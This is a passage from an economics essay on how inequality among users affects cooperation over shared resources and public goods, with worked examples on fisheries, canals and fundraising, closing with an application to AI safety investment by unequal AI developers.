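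The effect looks modest, however. In the main estimate, a difference of 18 percentage points in the share of non-farm households goes with a difference of about 0.3 in the score, while active associations scored 2.9 points higher on average than inactive ones. The regressions also left out four associations where towns had grown so fast that nobody had reliable household records, and farmers there may well have had the most opportunities to leave. And a high share of non-farm households could mean that rich farmers, poor farmers or both have other work within reach, so the study can't show which group stops cooperating first.

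### Outside income can also pay for restraint

So far, we have assumed that a fisher must leave the fishery to earn outside income. If he can earn it while he stays, that income may help the fish.

Suppose two equal fishers each need 30 fish to get through the first season and have no savings or credit, so together they have to catch 60. The other 40 grow to 160, and each fisher catches 110 over the two seasons. If each had a part-time job that paid the equivalent of 30 fish, they could leave the whole stock alone in the first season and catch 200 each in the second.

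Baland and Platteau make this argument for resources that need time to recover. Restoring a forest or a fish stock may require users to harvest much less for years, and poor people in places with bad credit markets often can't afford to. Some replanting schemes, such as Arabari in West Bengal and Guesselbodi in Niger, succeeded partly because they compensated poor users for the income they lost.

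Compensation may have to be larger for users who have good alternatives. Such a user may prefer to harvest everything now and then switch to another activity, so the payment also has to cover what they would gain by doing that. A poor user with no alternative already wants the resource to last and may only need help getting through the first few years.

Researchers disagree about whether dependence on a resource helps people manage it. FAO's *Conditions for successful collective action* lists high dependence among the conditions that most authors agree on, but *To fish or not to fish*, a study of fishing in Benin, cites research in which lower dependence helped successful management emerge. Both could be right, because people who depend on a resource have more to gain from protecting it but can also find it harder to use less of it now.

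The effect of an outside job also depends on what people have to contribute, because the job takes up time. When the shared good is a canal that needs cleaning, some of that time comes out of maintenance. In a fishery, some of it comes out of fishing, which helps the stock.

### Outside markets when people can punish cheats

In the two-season fishery, nobody can punish a fisher who catches all the fish and leaves. *Inequality and outside options in common-property resource use* (Tarui, 2007) studies a village where later generations can punish overharvesting. An earlier version, *Common-Property Resource Use and Outside Options* (Tarui, 2004), sets out the model in detail. People live for two periods. The young harvest the resource and give part of the catch to the old, who can no longer work. If someone takes too much or gives too little, the young of the next generation give him nothing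 in his old age, and cooperation ends.

Tarui finds that the effect of outside opportunities on cooperation depends on the kind of opportunity. Access to paid work doesn't undermine cooperation and can make it possible where it wasn't before, because good wages draw people away from harvesting. Access to credit helps if people can use it profitably to make other goods, but it can hurt if it mainly lets them buy better harvesting equipment, since someone who cheats can then take more.

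Access to a market for the catch can undermine cooperation if the fee for reaching it is in a middle range. Suppose each young person's sustainable catch is 60 fish, but a cheat can take 100, and people care as much about old age as about youth. A villager who pays a fixed fee can reach a market where one fish buys one unit of manufactured goods. Tarui's conditions then imply that cooperation survives if the fee is at most 20 or at least 40, but not if it is in between. A fee of 30, for example, is half of an honest catch but less than a third of a cheat's, so the market makes cheating more attractive relative to cooperating. When the fee is low, honest villagers gain so much from trade that they don't want to risk losing support in old age, and when it is very high, even cheats gain little. A road that makes the market somewhat cheaper to reach could therefore damage cooperation more than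 no road or a very good one.

Whether inequality matters in this village depends on how people divide the catch. If they keep shares in proportion to their effort, differences in productivity don't affect whether cooperation can last. If everyone gets an equal share, the most productive person has the most to gain from cheating. With the numbers above and no outside market, two young people who could each take 100 fish would cooperate. If one could take 130 and the other 70, the first would cheat, because cooperation is worth the equivalent of only 120 fish to him.

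Tarui finds no U-shape, because even a person who does all the harvesting in his generation won't live to enjoy what he leaves to later ones. He still has a reason to take too much, and only the prospect of going without support in old age deters him.

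## Does it help if the richest actor contributes first?

So far, the farmers in the canal village have all chosen their contributions at the same time. In practice, one person often goes first. Vesterlund (2002) notes in *The informational value of sequential fundraising* that large fundraising campaigns typically open by announcing a big gift, in the hope that other donors will follow. But the economist Hal Varian concluded in 1994 that if the first gift is final and everyone knows what the good is worth, the total given is never higher than when everyone gives at once, and it can be much lower.

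### Leaving the rest to the follower

Suppose two farmers own 120 units of wealth between them and have the usual payoff $x_i \times G$. Farmer 1 gives $g_1$ and can't add to it later. Farmer 2 sees this gift and then chooses his own. His full income is $w_2 + g_1$ and he wants to put half of it into upkeep, so as long as he contributes,

$$G = \frac{w_2 + g_1}{2}.$$

Each unit that farmer 1 gives raises upkeep by only half a unit, because farmer 2 responds by giving half a unit less. Farmer 1 ignores this response when they choose at the same time, but if he moves first, he takes it into account and gives less. His payoff from moving first is $(w_1-g_1)(w_2+g_1)/2$, which is highest at $g_1 = (w_1-w_2)/2$, or at zero if he is the poorer farmer.

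| Wealth | Who goes first | Contributions | Upkeep $G$ | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | Nobody | 20, 20 | 40 | 1,600, 1,600 |
| 60, 60 | The first farmer | 0, 30 | 30 | 1,800, 900 |
| 70, 50 | Nobody | 30, 10 | 40 | 1,600, 1,600 |
| 70, 50 | The richer farmer | 10, 20 | 30 | 1,800, 900 |
| 70, 50 | The poorer farmer | 35, 0 | 35 | 1,225, 1,750 |
| 90, 30 | Nobody, or either farmer | 45, 0 | 45 | 2,025, 1,350 |

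When the farmers are about equally rich, the one who contributes first gains at the follower's expense. If they have 70 and 50 units, the canal receives the least when the richer farmer goes first.

A much richer farmer gains nothing from contributing first. He could still give little and let his neighbour top it up, for a payoff of 1,800. But once he owns more than about 85 of the 120 units, his neighbour has so little to add that the richer farmer does better by paying for all the upkeep himself, for a payoff of $w_1^2/4$. At that point upkeep jumps from 30 to more than 42, and the order of moves no longer matters. Below that threshold, transfers between the farmers leave upkeep at 30 if the richer one contributes first, so a form of neutrality still holds.

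Ley shows with a diagram that whenever upkeep and private consumption are both normal goods, the leader never gives more than he would if the two chose at the same time, and the follower never gives less.

In the linear share model, a richer actor who moves first can avoid what Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. Suppose two farmers own 60 and 40 percent of the land, and the total benefit is $20\sqrt{G}$ as before. If they choose at the same time, the larger owner pays for 36 units of upkeep and the smaller one pays nothing. If the larger owner can first commit to giving nothing, the smaller one buys the 16 units he would want on his own. The larger owner's net gain then rises from 36 to 48, even though the canal gets less than half as much upkeep. He would do better by paying for the upkeep himself only if he owned more than two thirds of the land.

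The larger owner would pay up to 12 to go first and the smaller owner up to 32, because free riding is worth more when the other person will provide a lot. Varian proved that this holds generally in such a model, unless one actor wants the good so much that he would pay for all of it anyway. So if the village auctioned the right to go first, the smaller owner would win and upkeep would stay at 36.

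### Can the first giver really stop there?

The leader gains from going first only if he cannot give again. Vesterlund doubts that this is realistic, since a fundraiser who wants as much money as possible would hardly refuse a second donation. If the leader can give again while the follower decides, a small first gift no longer convinces the follower that he will give no more. With 60 units each, both farmers expect the leader to top up his gift to 20, so upkeep returns to 40 and going first makes no difference.

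The leader may also be unsure how his neighbour will respond. Suppose there is an even chance that the neighbour doesn't use the canal and so will give nothing. The leader with 60 units then gives 20 instead of nothing. Average upkeep is 30, compared with about 34 if they choose together, so giving in sequence lowers upkeep by less than before. *On sequential and simultaneous contributions under incomplete information* (2011) finds that when contributors don't know how much the others value the good, giving in sequence can even raise the expected total.

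*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* reports a two-player laboratory test of Varian's game, with payoffs like those in the linear share model. Total contributions were lower when players moved in sequence, as Varian predicted. But some followers punished a low first gift by giving less than would have been best for themselves. This led first movers to give more than predicted, and the expected advantage of going first did not appear. In another experiment, *Endogenous Move Structure and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (2010), players could choose when to give. They avoided the harmful order, in which the player who values the good more commits first to a low contribution.

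### When the first giver knows more

Fundraisers might still be right to announce early gifts if later donors can learn something from them. Hermalin (1998), in *Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership*, models why rational people would follow a leader who can't compel them and has a reason to mislead them. The leader is a team member who knows how well effort will pay off. If she simply told the others that the project was promising, they would have no reason to believe her, because she gains from their effort either way. If they see her work hard first, they can infer that she expects the work to pay off.

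In Hermalin's team, unlike in the canal village, one member's effort doesn't make the others want to do less. Vesterlund points out that this difference matters a great deal, because when the public good is of the usual kind and the leader can commit to a single gift, a charity would often do better not to announce the gift.

Vesterlund's own model therefore lets the first donor give again. In it, a charity is either useful or worthless, and the first donor can pay to find out which. She shows that announcing the first gift can reveal that a charity is useful, and that a useful charity can receive more this way than if everybody had known its quality from the start.

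*Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni, 2006) adds a third possibility, that the charity is worth supporting but only modestly. Nobody benefits from tricking others into funding a worthless charity, but a leader who likes a modestly good one has a reason to exaggerate its quality so that others give more.

### How large must a convincing gift be?

Suppose the two farmers want to line their canal, and only one of them has tested the material. If the material is poor, each farmer's payoff is the usual $x_i \times G$, where $G$ is now the amount of lining. If it is good, the payoff is $x_i \times G^3$, so lining matters more relative to rice. The informed farmer contributes first and can add more while his neighbour decides what to give.

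If both farmers own 60 units and know that the material is good, they give 36 each. But a first gift of 36 would not prove that the material is good. If it were poor, and the neighbour took the gift as proof that it was good and also gave 36, the informed farmer would get 24 × 72 = 1,728, more than the 1,600 he gets when both know that the material is poor.

To be believed, he has to give so much that he wouldn't do it if the material were poor:

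$$(w_1 - g)\,G(g) \le U_{\text{poor}}.$$

Here $G(g)$ is the total if the neighbour takes the gift $g$ as proof of good material, and $U_{\text{poor}}$ is the informed farmer's payoff if he reveals to his neighbour that the material is poor. In the example, the gift must be at least 38.3.

The signal also works only if a farmer with good material is willing to give this much. He is willing because extra lining is worth more to him when the material is good, so he gains more from persuading his neighbour. Andreoni states this as a *single-crossing condition*, which requires that higher quality raise the value of an additional unit of the good, not just the value of the whole.

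The table shows what happens when the material is good.

| Wealth (informed, neighbour) | Informed farmer's gift if both know | Smallest convincing gift | Total if the neighbour assumes poor material | Total if both know | Total with a convincing first gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60 | 36 | 38.3 | 60 | 72 | 73.7 |
| 90, 30 | 66 | 58.7 | 67.5 | 72 | 72 |
| 30, 90 | 6 | 12.4 | 56.3 | 72 | 76.8 |

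In the first row, the first gift raises the total slightly above what it would be if both farmers knew the quality. This leaves the informed farmer with less private consumption than his neighbour, 21.7 units compared with 24.6.

A rich leader is easier to believe. The farmer with 90 units would give 66 for good material anyway, and nobody could suspect him of giving that much just to attract a few units from a neighbour who owns 30. The farmer with 30 units has much more to gain from deceiving a rich neighbour, so to be believed he has to give twice as much as he would if both farmers knew the quality.

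Andreoni also concludes that the richest person should lead, using a model in which anyone can pay to learn the quality of the public good. If people have the same tastes, the richest person sacrifices the least by investigating and then making an unusually large gift. Everyone would still prefer somebody else to do it, so if people don't know how much it costs the others to investigate, they may all wait for a while. Andreoni suggests that fundraisers or government grants could shorten the delay.

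But the person who can signal most cheaply may not be the one whose signal does the most good. In the example, a convincing gift from the richer farmer adds only 4.5 units to what the village would get if his neighbour assumed the material was poor. One from the poorer farmer adds about 20, because the neighbour he persuades has far more to give.

### Do followers learn from the leader, or return a favour?

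People may also copy a generous leader because they feel they should. *Leading-by-example and signaling in voluntary contribution games* (Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund, 2007) reports an experiment designed to separate this motive from learning, with 192 students at the University of Nottingham. Each student was either a leader or a follower for 18 rounds, with changing partners. In every round, each player could keep 40 pence or give it up so that both players received 0, 30 or 60 pence, with equal probability. The leader always knew which amount applied.

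If we count the 40 pence as one unit, player $i$'s payoff is

$$1 - g_i + m\,(g_1+g_2),$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if the player contributes and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is 0, 0.75 or 1.5. A player who acts alone should contribute only when $m$ is above 1. A leader whose follower will copy her compares $2m$ with 1, so she should contribute whenever $m$ is above one half, which is also when contributing is best for the pair. A follower who doesn't know $m$ expects 0.75 on average and should keep his money. But if the leader has contributed, $m$ must be 0.75 or 1.5. The average of these is 1.125, so he should contribute too.

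In half of the sessions, the followers also knew the value, so they had nothing to learn from the leader. If leading still raised contributions in those sessions, the likely reason would be reciprocity or a dislike of unequal payoffs.

| | Moving together | Leader first |
|---|---|---|
| Follower doesn't know the value: total contributions | 77 | 117 |
| Leaders who contribute when it is 30 pence | 15% | 75% |
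| Followers who contribute when it is 30 pence | 29% | 64% |
| Follower knows the value: total contributions | 87 | 81 |
| Leaders who contribute when it is 30 pence | 16% | 27% |
| Followers who contribute when it is 30 pence | 27% | 9% |

(Totals are averages per session, out of a possible 216.)

Leading raised total contributions by about half when followers could learn something from the leader's choice, but made no significant difference otherwise. When both players knew that the value was 30 pence, a third of followers reciprocated the leader's contribution, and none contributed if the leader hadn't. This was just enough for a leader to break even, and most leaders kept their money.

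Players seem to understand the advantage of letting the informed person lead. In *After you*, Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2005) let pairs vote on whether the follower, who didn't know the value of the public good, would see the leader's choice. Both had to agree, and 81 percent of pairs chose to show it. These pairs made 1.15 contributions per round out of a possible 2, compared with 0.46 among the other pairs. Part of this gap may be due to the kind of people who voted against showing the choice. When the experimenters made this decision for the pairs, contributions were 1.09 if the follower saw the leader's choice and 0.71 if not.

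The evidence against reciprocity isn't conclusive. *Leadership in Teams* reports another experiment based on Hermalin's theory, in which leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through signalling. Potters and colleagues suggest that this game was harder to understand, had several equilibria and gave the players more opportunity to reciprocate because they met repeatedly. Yu and Kocher (2020) list several experiments in which leading by example raised contributions and about as many in which the effect was weak or not significant.

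Players in the Nottingham experiments had equal amounts to give, so the results don't show whether a rich leader is more persuasive. The field experiment in *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations* comes closer to testing this, because the lead donor was vastly richer than the people it was meant to persuade. A charity told potential donors that another donor would match their gifts, and told only some of them that this donor was the Gates Foundation. Among people who had not given to the charity before, naming the foundation raised revenue per request by 51 percent and the chance of a donation by 26 percent. Since both groups heard about a matching donor, the difference must come from the name. New donors presumably know little about a charity, so this fits the signalling theory. But the foundation is famous for checking its projects as well as for its wealth, and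 the experiment doesn't show which of the two persuaded people.

### When free riding and learning happen together

In the Nottingham game, the leader's gift affects a follower's best choice only through what the follower learns from it. He has no reason to give less because the leader has already given, so the free riding in Varian's model can't occur. With most shared goods, the leader's gift can both inform followers and give them a reason to contribute less.

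Suppose the two farmers with 60 units each are lining their canal again, but the informed farmer's first gift is now final. Without seeing a first gift, the neighbour would assume the material was poor.

| What is true and what the neighbour knows | Total when they choose together | Total when the informed farmer goes first |
|---|---|---|
| Good material, neighbour doesn't know | 60 | 71 |
| Good material, neighbour knows | 72 | 67.5 |
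| Poor material, neighbour already assumes this | 40 | 30 |

In the first row, the leader has to give about 35 units for his neighbour to believe him, and the effect of what the neighbour learns outweighs the free riding. In the other two rows, the neighbour learns nothing new, so the only effect is free riding.

Signalling should therefore outweigh free riding when the leader knows something important that the followers don't, and the followers have enough wealth to act on it. The signalling effect is stronger if the leader can give again later or if one person's effort can't easily replace another's. Free riding should be the larger effect when everyone already knows what the good is worth, the first gift is final, and the leader isn't much richer than the rest. If the leader is so rich that he would pay for everything anyway, going first makes no difference unless his gift persuades somebody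 else to contribute.

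## Can unequal actors agree on rules or payments that do better?

In most of the models so far, people decide separately how much to give or take. They could also raise their joint surplus by agreeing on a limit or paying one another to contribute more. But nobody has to accept an agreement that leaves them worse off, and the more unequal the members are, the more likely a given rule is to leave one of them worse off.

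### Why the best shrimpers refuse a quota

Johnson and Libecap (1982), in *Contracting Problems and Regulation*, asked why Texas shrimp fishers had not agreed to limit their catches, although the fishery had too many boats and the catch per boat was falling. The simplest limit would have been the same quota for everyone. But the shrimpers differed mainly in skill, and a uniform quota makes the most skilled give up the most, because they have the largest catches. As Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan explain the argument, everyone gains the same amount from the fishery's recovery, so the best fishers can lose overall. Compensation or individual quotas could solve this in principle, but Johnson and Libecap thought both would be too difficult to administer.

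Kanbur (1992), in *Heterogeneity, Distribution, and Cooperation in Common Property Resource Management*, turned the argument into an example with two users. If user $i$ takes $y_i$ from the resource, his payoff is

$$a_i y_i - \tfrac{1}{2}y_i^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(y_1+y_2)^2.$$

Here $a_i$ is what a unit of use is worth to him, the middle term is his private cost, and the last term is the damage their combined use does to each of them.

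| Value of use ($a_1$, $a_2$) | Use if each chooses alone | Payoffs | Use with the highest joint surplus | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 45 | 15, 15 | 112.5, 112.5 | 9, 9 | 202.5, 202.5 |
| 60, 30 | 30, 0 | 900, −450 | 20, 0 | 800, −200 |

When the users are equal, both gain from cutting back. In the second row, cutting back would raise joint surplus from 450 to 600, but the high-value user would lose 100. His neighbour already takes nothing, so the neighbour cannot offer to cut back in return and could only offer money. Any payment to the high-value user between 100 and 250 would leave both better off.

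Kanbur calculated that the high-value user starts to lose from the agreement when a unit of use is worth 1.2 times as much to him as to the other user. That figure is too low, because the paper's "joint optimum" doesn't maximise the sum of the payoffs. With the correct optimum, he starts to lose at a ratio of about 1.7. The argument still holds, but it takes more inequality to block the agreement.

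A more valuable resource doesn't make agreement easier. If both values in the second row doubled, the high-value user would lose 400 instead of 100. Kanbur sees a similar pattern in Mawelle, a Sri Lankan fishing village where families had long taken turns with their nets. A new road and an ice factory helped raise the price of fish fourfold between 1938 and 1941. Outside investors and local factions bought shares in nets, the number of nets grew, and the turn-taking broke down. The population was also growing, so unequal interests are probably only part of the explanation.

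### Equal rules for unequal fishers

Baland and Platteau (1998), in *Wealth Inequality and Efficiency in the Commons, Part II*, studied groups that can use only crude rules, such as equal quotas or a flat tax. They found that inequality magnifies the effect of these rules on who gains and who loses. So if everyone has to gain, the more unequal the group is, the less it can improve efficiency.

In the lagoon from the earlier example, each boat catches $60 - B$ fish when $B$ boats are out, and the total catch is highest with 30 boats. Suppose there are two fishers, and the poorer one can afford only 12 boats.

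| Rule | Boats | Catches | Total catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24, 12 | 576, 288 | 864 |
| At most 15 boats each | 15, 12 | 495, 396 | 891 |
| A charge of 12 fish per boat, returned as 180 fish to each | 18, 12 | 504, 396 | 900 |
| 30 boats, divided in proportion to past use | 20, 10 | 600, 300 | 900 |

The equal quota doesn't restrict the smaller fisher. The larger one has to make the whole cut and loses 81 fish, so he rejects the quota. He also rejects the flat charge, because he pays most of it and gets only half of it back.

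If both fishers could afford 20 boats, any equal quota between 10 and 20 boats would make both better off. If the smaller fisher could afford only 18, the quota would have to be between about 13 and 17. If he could afford only 17, no equal quota would benefit both, because the larger fisher would catch 462 fish without a rule and at most 450 under any equal quota that restricts both of them.

Quotas proportional to past use avoid the problem, because each fisher keeps his old share of a larger catch. But somebody has to know everyone's past use, and fishers who expect such a rule have a reason to send out extra boats beforehand. In the Nova Scotia lobster fishery, according to the FAO, fishermen understood the need for conservation but never agreed on how to divide the cutbacks. The number of traps they wanted for themselves was very different from the number they thought should be standard.

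Many villages choose uniform rules even though they know their members differ. Baland and Platteau suggest that this avoids arguments about how much each user can catch, which users have a reason to lie about. In Senegal, many fishermen denied that some of them were more skilled than others and attributed better catches to luck. Uniform rules also fit village ethics. Access to the commons is a sign of belonging to the group, so unequal quotas can look like a ranking of members, and a cash payment can look like an attempt to buy somebody out.

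Some groups have found ways around this. In the Zanjera Danum irrigation system in the Philippines, each share comes with a parcel of land near the head of the canal, one near the tail and others in between, so every farmer wants the water to reach the end, whether they hold one share or many. *The Efficiency Gains from Coordinating Use of a Shared Resource* (Deacon, Parker and Costello) describes an Alaskan salmon fishery that didn't need everybody's agreement. The regulator reserved part of the total quota for a voluntary cooperative, whose members differed from one another, and anyone who preferred to fish independently could compete for the rest.

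### Will they keep to the rule?

Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan point out that Kanbur's test is weak, because both users may prefer the agreement to having none while each still does best by breaking it if the other complies. Under the proportional quota, the larger fisher could raise his catch from 600 to 625 by launching 25 boats, and the smaller one could raise his from 300 to 336 by using all 12. McCarthy, Sadoulet and de Janvry (1998), in *Common Pool Resource Appropriation under Costly Cooperation*, assume that cooperation costs more when members are more tempted to cheat. Under that assumption, differences between members can affect both whether they cooperate and how well.

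Dayton-Johnson and Bardhan also compare several rules in their two-season fishery, with and without exit options. In the earlier example, 100 fish quadruple if left alone, and each of the 400 units of capacity can earn 0.3 elsewhere.

The fishers could first redistribute capacity. When they had 260 and 140 units, the stock collapsed. If the larger fisher gives the smaller one 3 units, waiting becomes worthwhile for both. The larger fisher then catches 257 instead of 143, so he should be willing to make the transfer.

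They could also agree to split the second-season catch equally, with none of it going to anyone who fishes early. Without the exit option, this works however unequal they are, because each fisher can take at most 100 fish early but gets 200, half of the grown stock, by waiting. With the exit option, a fisher who has more than about 333 units does better by taking the 100 fish and leaving. An equal split can therefore fail for the same reason as a uniform quota.

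If each unit of capacity can earn 0.6 elsewhere, no division of the catch will satisfy two equal fishers, because each could get 220 by leaving and there are only 400 fish to share. Confiscating early catches still works, because a fisher who leaves would have only his outside earnings of 120, compared with 200 if he waits.

Sometimes only one of the fishers has the power to confiscate. If the smaller fisher is more tempted to fish early, the larger one needs this power. But if the larger fisher wants to leave, as can happen with convex exit options, it is better for the smaller one to have it.

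### Why a subsidy can work where a transfer fails

Payments can also encourage people to contribute more to a public good. A subsidy does this by reducing how much rice a farmer gives up for each extra unit of upkeep. Under neutrality, moving money between contributors changes what each of them owns but leaves that amount at one unit of rice.

Andreoni and Bergstrom (1996), in *Do government subsidies increase the private supply of public goods?*, consider a government that refunds a fraction $\beta$ of every contribution and charges farmer $i$ a fixed fraction $\tau_i$ of the total bill. When he gives one more unit, he gets $\beta$ back and his tax rises by $\tau_i\beta$. His price for a unit of upkeep is therefore

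$$1 - \beta(1-\tau_i).$$

Suppose the three farmers own 40 units each, and the government refunds half of their contributions and taxes them equally to fund the refund. The net price of contributing one unit falls to two thirds of a unit, upkeep rises from 30 to 40, and each farmer's payoff rises from 900 to 1,067. Each farmer pays 6.7 in tax. If the government had spent the same tax directly on the canal, crowding out would have kept upkeep at 30. As the refund approaches 100 percent, upkeep approaches the efficient 60.

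Andreoni and Bergstrom prove that a higher subsidy rate raises provision if the public good and private consumption are both normal goods. This holds whatever people's tastes are and even if some people give nothing.

The effect of a subsidy depends on where the money comes from. Suppose the government collects a fixed tax from each farmer, pays the refunds out of it and spends the rest on canal upkeep. If a farmer gives one more unit and gets half of it back, the government has half a unit less to spend on upkeep. The farmer has paid half a unit and total upkeep has risen by half a unit, so a unit of upkeep still costs him one unit. Such a subsidy changes nothing unless somebody's fixed tax exceeds what he would have given voluntarily.

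When wealth is unequal, it also matters who pays for a subsidy. The table shows a 50 percent subsidy in the village where the farmers own 60, 40 and 20 units.

| Who pays for the subsidy | Upkeep $G$ | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | 33.3 | 1,111, 1,111, 667 |
| The two richer farmers, half each | 40 | 1,200, 1,200, 800 |
| All three, a third each | 46.2 | 1,420, 1,420, 568 |

Equal tax shares provide more upkeep but make the poorest farmer worse off. If every farmer has a veto, the village has to accept the smaller improvement, much as Baland and Platteau found for quotas.

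### When contributors subsidise each other

A group may not have a government that can do this. Varian proposed a scheme in which two contributors each announce the rate at which they will subsidise the other's contributions, and then both decide how much to give. The only equilibrium is a *Lindahl allocation*, in which each person pays a price per unit that matches what the unit is worth to him, and both want the same, efficient amount.

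If two farmers in the linear share model own 60 and 40 percent of the land, each can subsidise the other's contributions at a rate equal to his own share of the land. The larger owner then pays 0.6 of the next unit and the smaller owner 0.4, whoever contributes it. With these subsidies, both want 100 units of upkeep, whereas the larger owner would have bought only 36 by himself.

Joint surplus rises from 84 to 100, but the smaller owner's net gain falls from 48 to 40. Before, he had 36 units of upkeep for free, and now he pays 40 towards 100 units. With this benefit function, any inequality in land makes the smaller owner lose from the scheme. He would take part only if he had no choice or if the larger owner, who gains 24, compensated him.

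Large groups have a further problem, because each member would like somebody else to pay the subsidies. Varian describes related games that lead to a Lindahl allocation in larger groups too.

### Small matching grants

People can also match one another's contributions at a low rate. *Participation constraints of matching mechanisms* (Liu, 2019) shows that if everyone already contributes, there is always some small matching scheme that benefits everybody, whatever their preferences.

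The details matter, though. Suppose two farmers have the payoff $x_i \times G$ and own 70 and 50 units.

| Matching | Upkeep $G$ | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 1,600, 1,600 |
| The richer farmer adds 10% to the other's gift | 41.3 | 1,702, 1,547 |
| The same, but he also promises to keep giving 30 of his own | 42.5 | 1,652, 1,642 |
| Each adds 10% to the other's gift | 42.6 | 1,648, 1,648 |

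In the second row, the farmer who receives the matching money is worse off because the match leads him to give more, and the richer farmer then cuts his own gift. Liu (2014), in *Pareto Improvements under Matching Mechanisms in a Public Good Economy*, finds more generally that when both contribute, a player gains by providing a match and loses by accepting one, so both have a reason to offer one. The third row follows *Global public goods and unilateral matching mechanisms*, in which a leader promises to keep its own contribution at the original level and also offers a small match.

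Strong inequality can prevent any small matching scheme from benefiting both farmers. If they own 90 and 30 units, for example, the poorer farmer gives nothing, and a 10 percent match from the richer one isn't enough to change that. If the poorer farmer matches the richer one's gift instead, he pays a full unit for upkeep that is worth only two thirds of a unit to him.

### What people have to know, and what they have to enforce

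An equal quota requires the least information, since someone only has to count boats, but it is also the rule that unequal users are most likely to reject. A government can raise provision with a tax-financed subsidy without knowing anyone's tastes, as long as it can collect the tax. But it has to know those tastes at least roughly to choose tax shares that leave nobody worse off. Under Varian's scheme, no official has to know what the canal is worth to each farmer, but the farmers have to know this about each other, and something has to bind them to the subsidies they announce.

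Small matching grants seem the most practical choice when no authority governs the contributors. Liu warns that incomplete information and promises that aren't credible can undermine these too. In the third row of the table, once the poorer farmer has given his 11.4 units, the richer one would gain by withholding the match and cutting his own gift. The gain is only about 3 on a payoff of 1,652, so a modest penalty or some concern for his reputation might be enough to stop him. But if the poorer farmer expects him to break the promise, the match has no effect, and upkeep goes back to 40.

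## Which contributions to AI safety fit these models, and who makes them?

Companies that develop advanced AI resemble the farmers along the canal in some ways. They differ enormously in wealth, no single authority governs them all, and each is safer if the others are careful. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, 2025) use "AI safety" to mean measures that prevent accidents, misuse and other harm from AI systems. They argue that markets provide too little of it because a company pays for its safety work but gets only part of the benefit. Inequality can reduce or worsen this shortfall, depending on the kind of safety work. Here, a *leader* is a developer that is ahead in computing power, money and model capability, and a *laggard* is one that is behind.

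### Sorting the contributions

Published safety research comes closest to the standard model, in which contributions add up. If one company publishes a better way to understand what happens inside an AI model, its rivals can use the method without leaving less of it for anyone else. If the companies had the same preferences, moving wealth among those that publish would leave the total amount of research unchanged, and a large enough wealth gap would leave only the richest publishing.

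But research doesn't add up as neatly as hours of digging, because one breakthrough can be worth more than a hundred minor papers. Blomquist and colleagues class breakthroughs as best-shot goods. So does AI Impacts (2016), which compares technical safety work to defending the Earth against asteroids, something a single country might well do for its own sake. It adds that this holds only if countries aren't racing each other. Costs also differ, because a leader can study dangers that appear only in the strongest models, so its money may buy research that a laggard's can't.

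Some safety research also makes models more capable. Blomquist and colleagues think monitoring tools, testing protocols and shutdown mechanisms are fairly easy to separate from capability work. They don't think this is true of much research on *alignment*, which tries to make a system pursue what people intend. A company may keep such research secret so that rivals can't use it, whereas no farmer had a reason to stop his neighbours' water from flowing.

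Preventing a catastrophe that any developer could cause is closer to a weakest-link good, like the flood bank. Blomquist and colleagues compare it to disease surveillance, since an outbreak can start wherever monitoring is poor. The match is loose because the risks from several developers accumulate. If developer $i$ causes a catastrophe with probability $p_i$, independently of the others, the chance that none of three developers does so is

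$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3).$$

Suppose the probabilities are 10, 1 and 1 percent. The overall risk is then 11.8 percent. It falls to 6.9 percent if the careless developer halves its own risk, but only to 10.9 percent if both careful ones halve theirs. The careless developer matters most, but extra care by the others still helps, whereas under the strict weakest-link rule it would be worthless. A careless developer that lags behind may also be harmless for now because its models can't yet do much damage. Other people can partly make up for carelessness, for example by repairing the software flaws that a model could exploit.

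A shared testing body has set-up costs, like the canal that needed a dredger. Somebody has to pay for staff and secure computers before it can test anything, so it may never exist unless one developer would gain enough to pay for it alone. But testing can start small. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own tests on the other's public models in 2025. They needed no new organisation to do this. A testing body could turn away companies that don't pay. It would then be a *club good*, which many can share but its owners can deny to outsiders.

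Safety that improves a product is partly a private good. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index is partly meant to help buyers choose a model, and if they use it that way, a developer that scores well gains customers. This is like canal work that mainly waters the farmer's own field, and Bardhan and colleagues proved that equality is best when that private benefit is large enough. The farmers in their model don't compete for customers, though. A safer product may take business from rivals, or it may help them by preventing a scandal that would put people off AI altogether.

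### How unequal are the developers?

Computing power is probably the best single measure of wealth here, because developers need it to build models and to study them. Revenue from AI is less informative, since Google and Meta can pay for their models with advertising revenue.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They counted cooling units on satellite images, worked out how much power the buildings could use, and inferred the number of chips from Huawei's sales. They estimated that the site, in Inner Mongolia, has roughly the computing power of 81,000 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, with a 90 percent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest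 AI data centre in the world, and the upper figure is about an eighth.

The gap in chip production is larger still. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts Huawei's total output of computing power at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The gap in power supply is much smaller. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts data centre capacity at 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China. China therefore seems to be short mainly of advanced chips.

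Developers with far less computing power can still come close in capability. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of AI coding agents, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This matters for the choice of public-goods model because a developer's money and computing power limit how much research it can fund, while its capability determines how much damage it could do. Moonshot may therefore contribute little to research but still be an important link in preventing damage.

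### Do the richest contribute the most?

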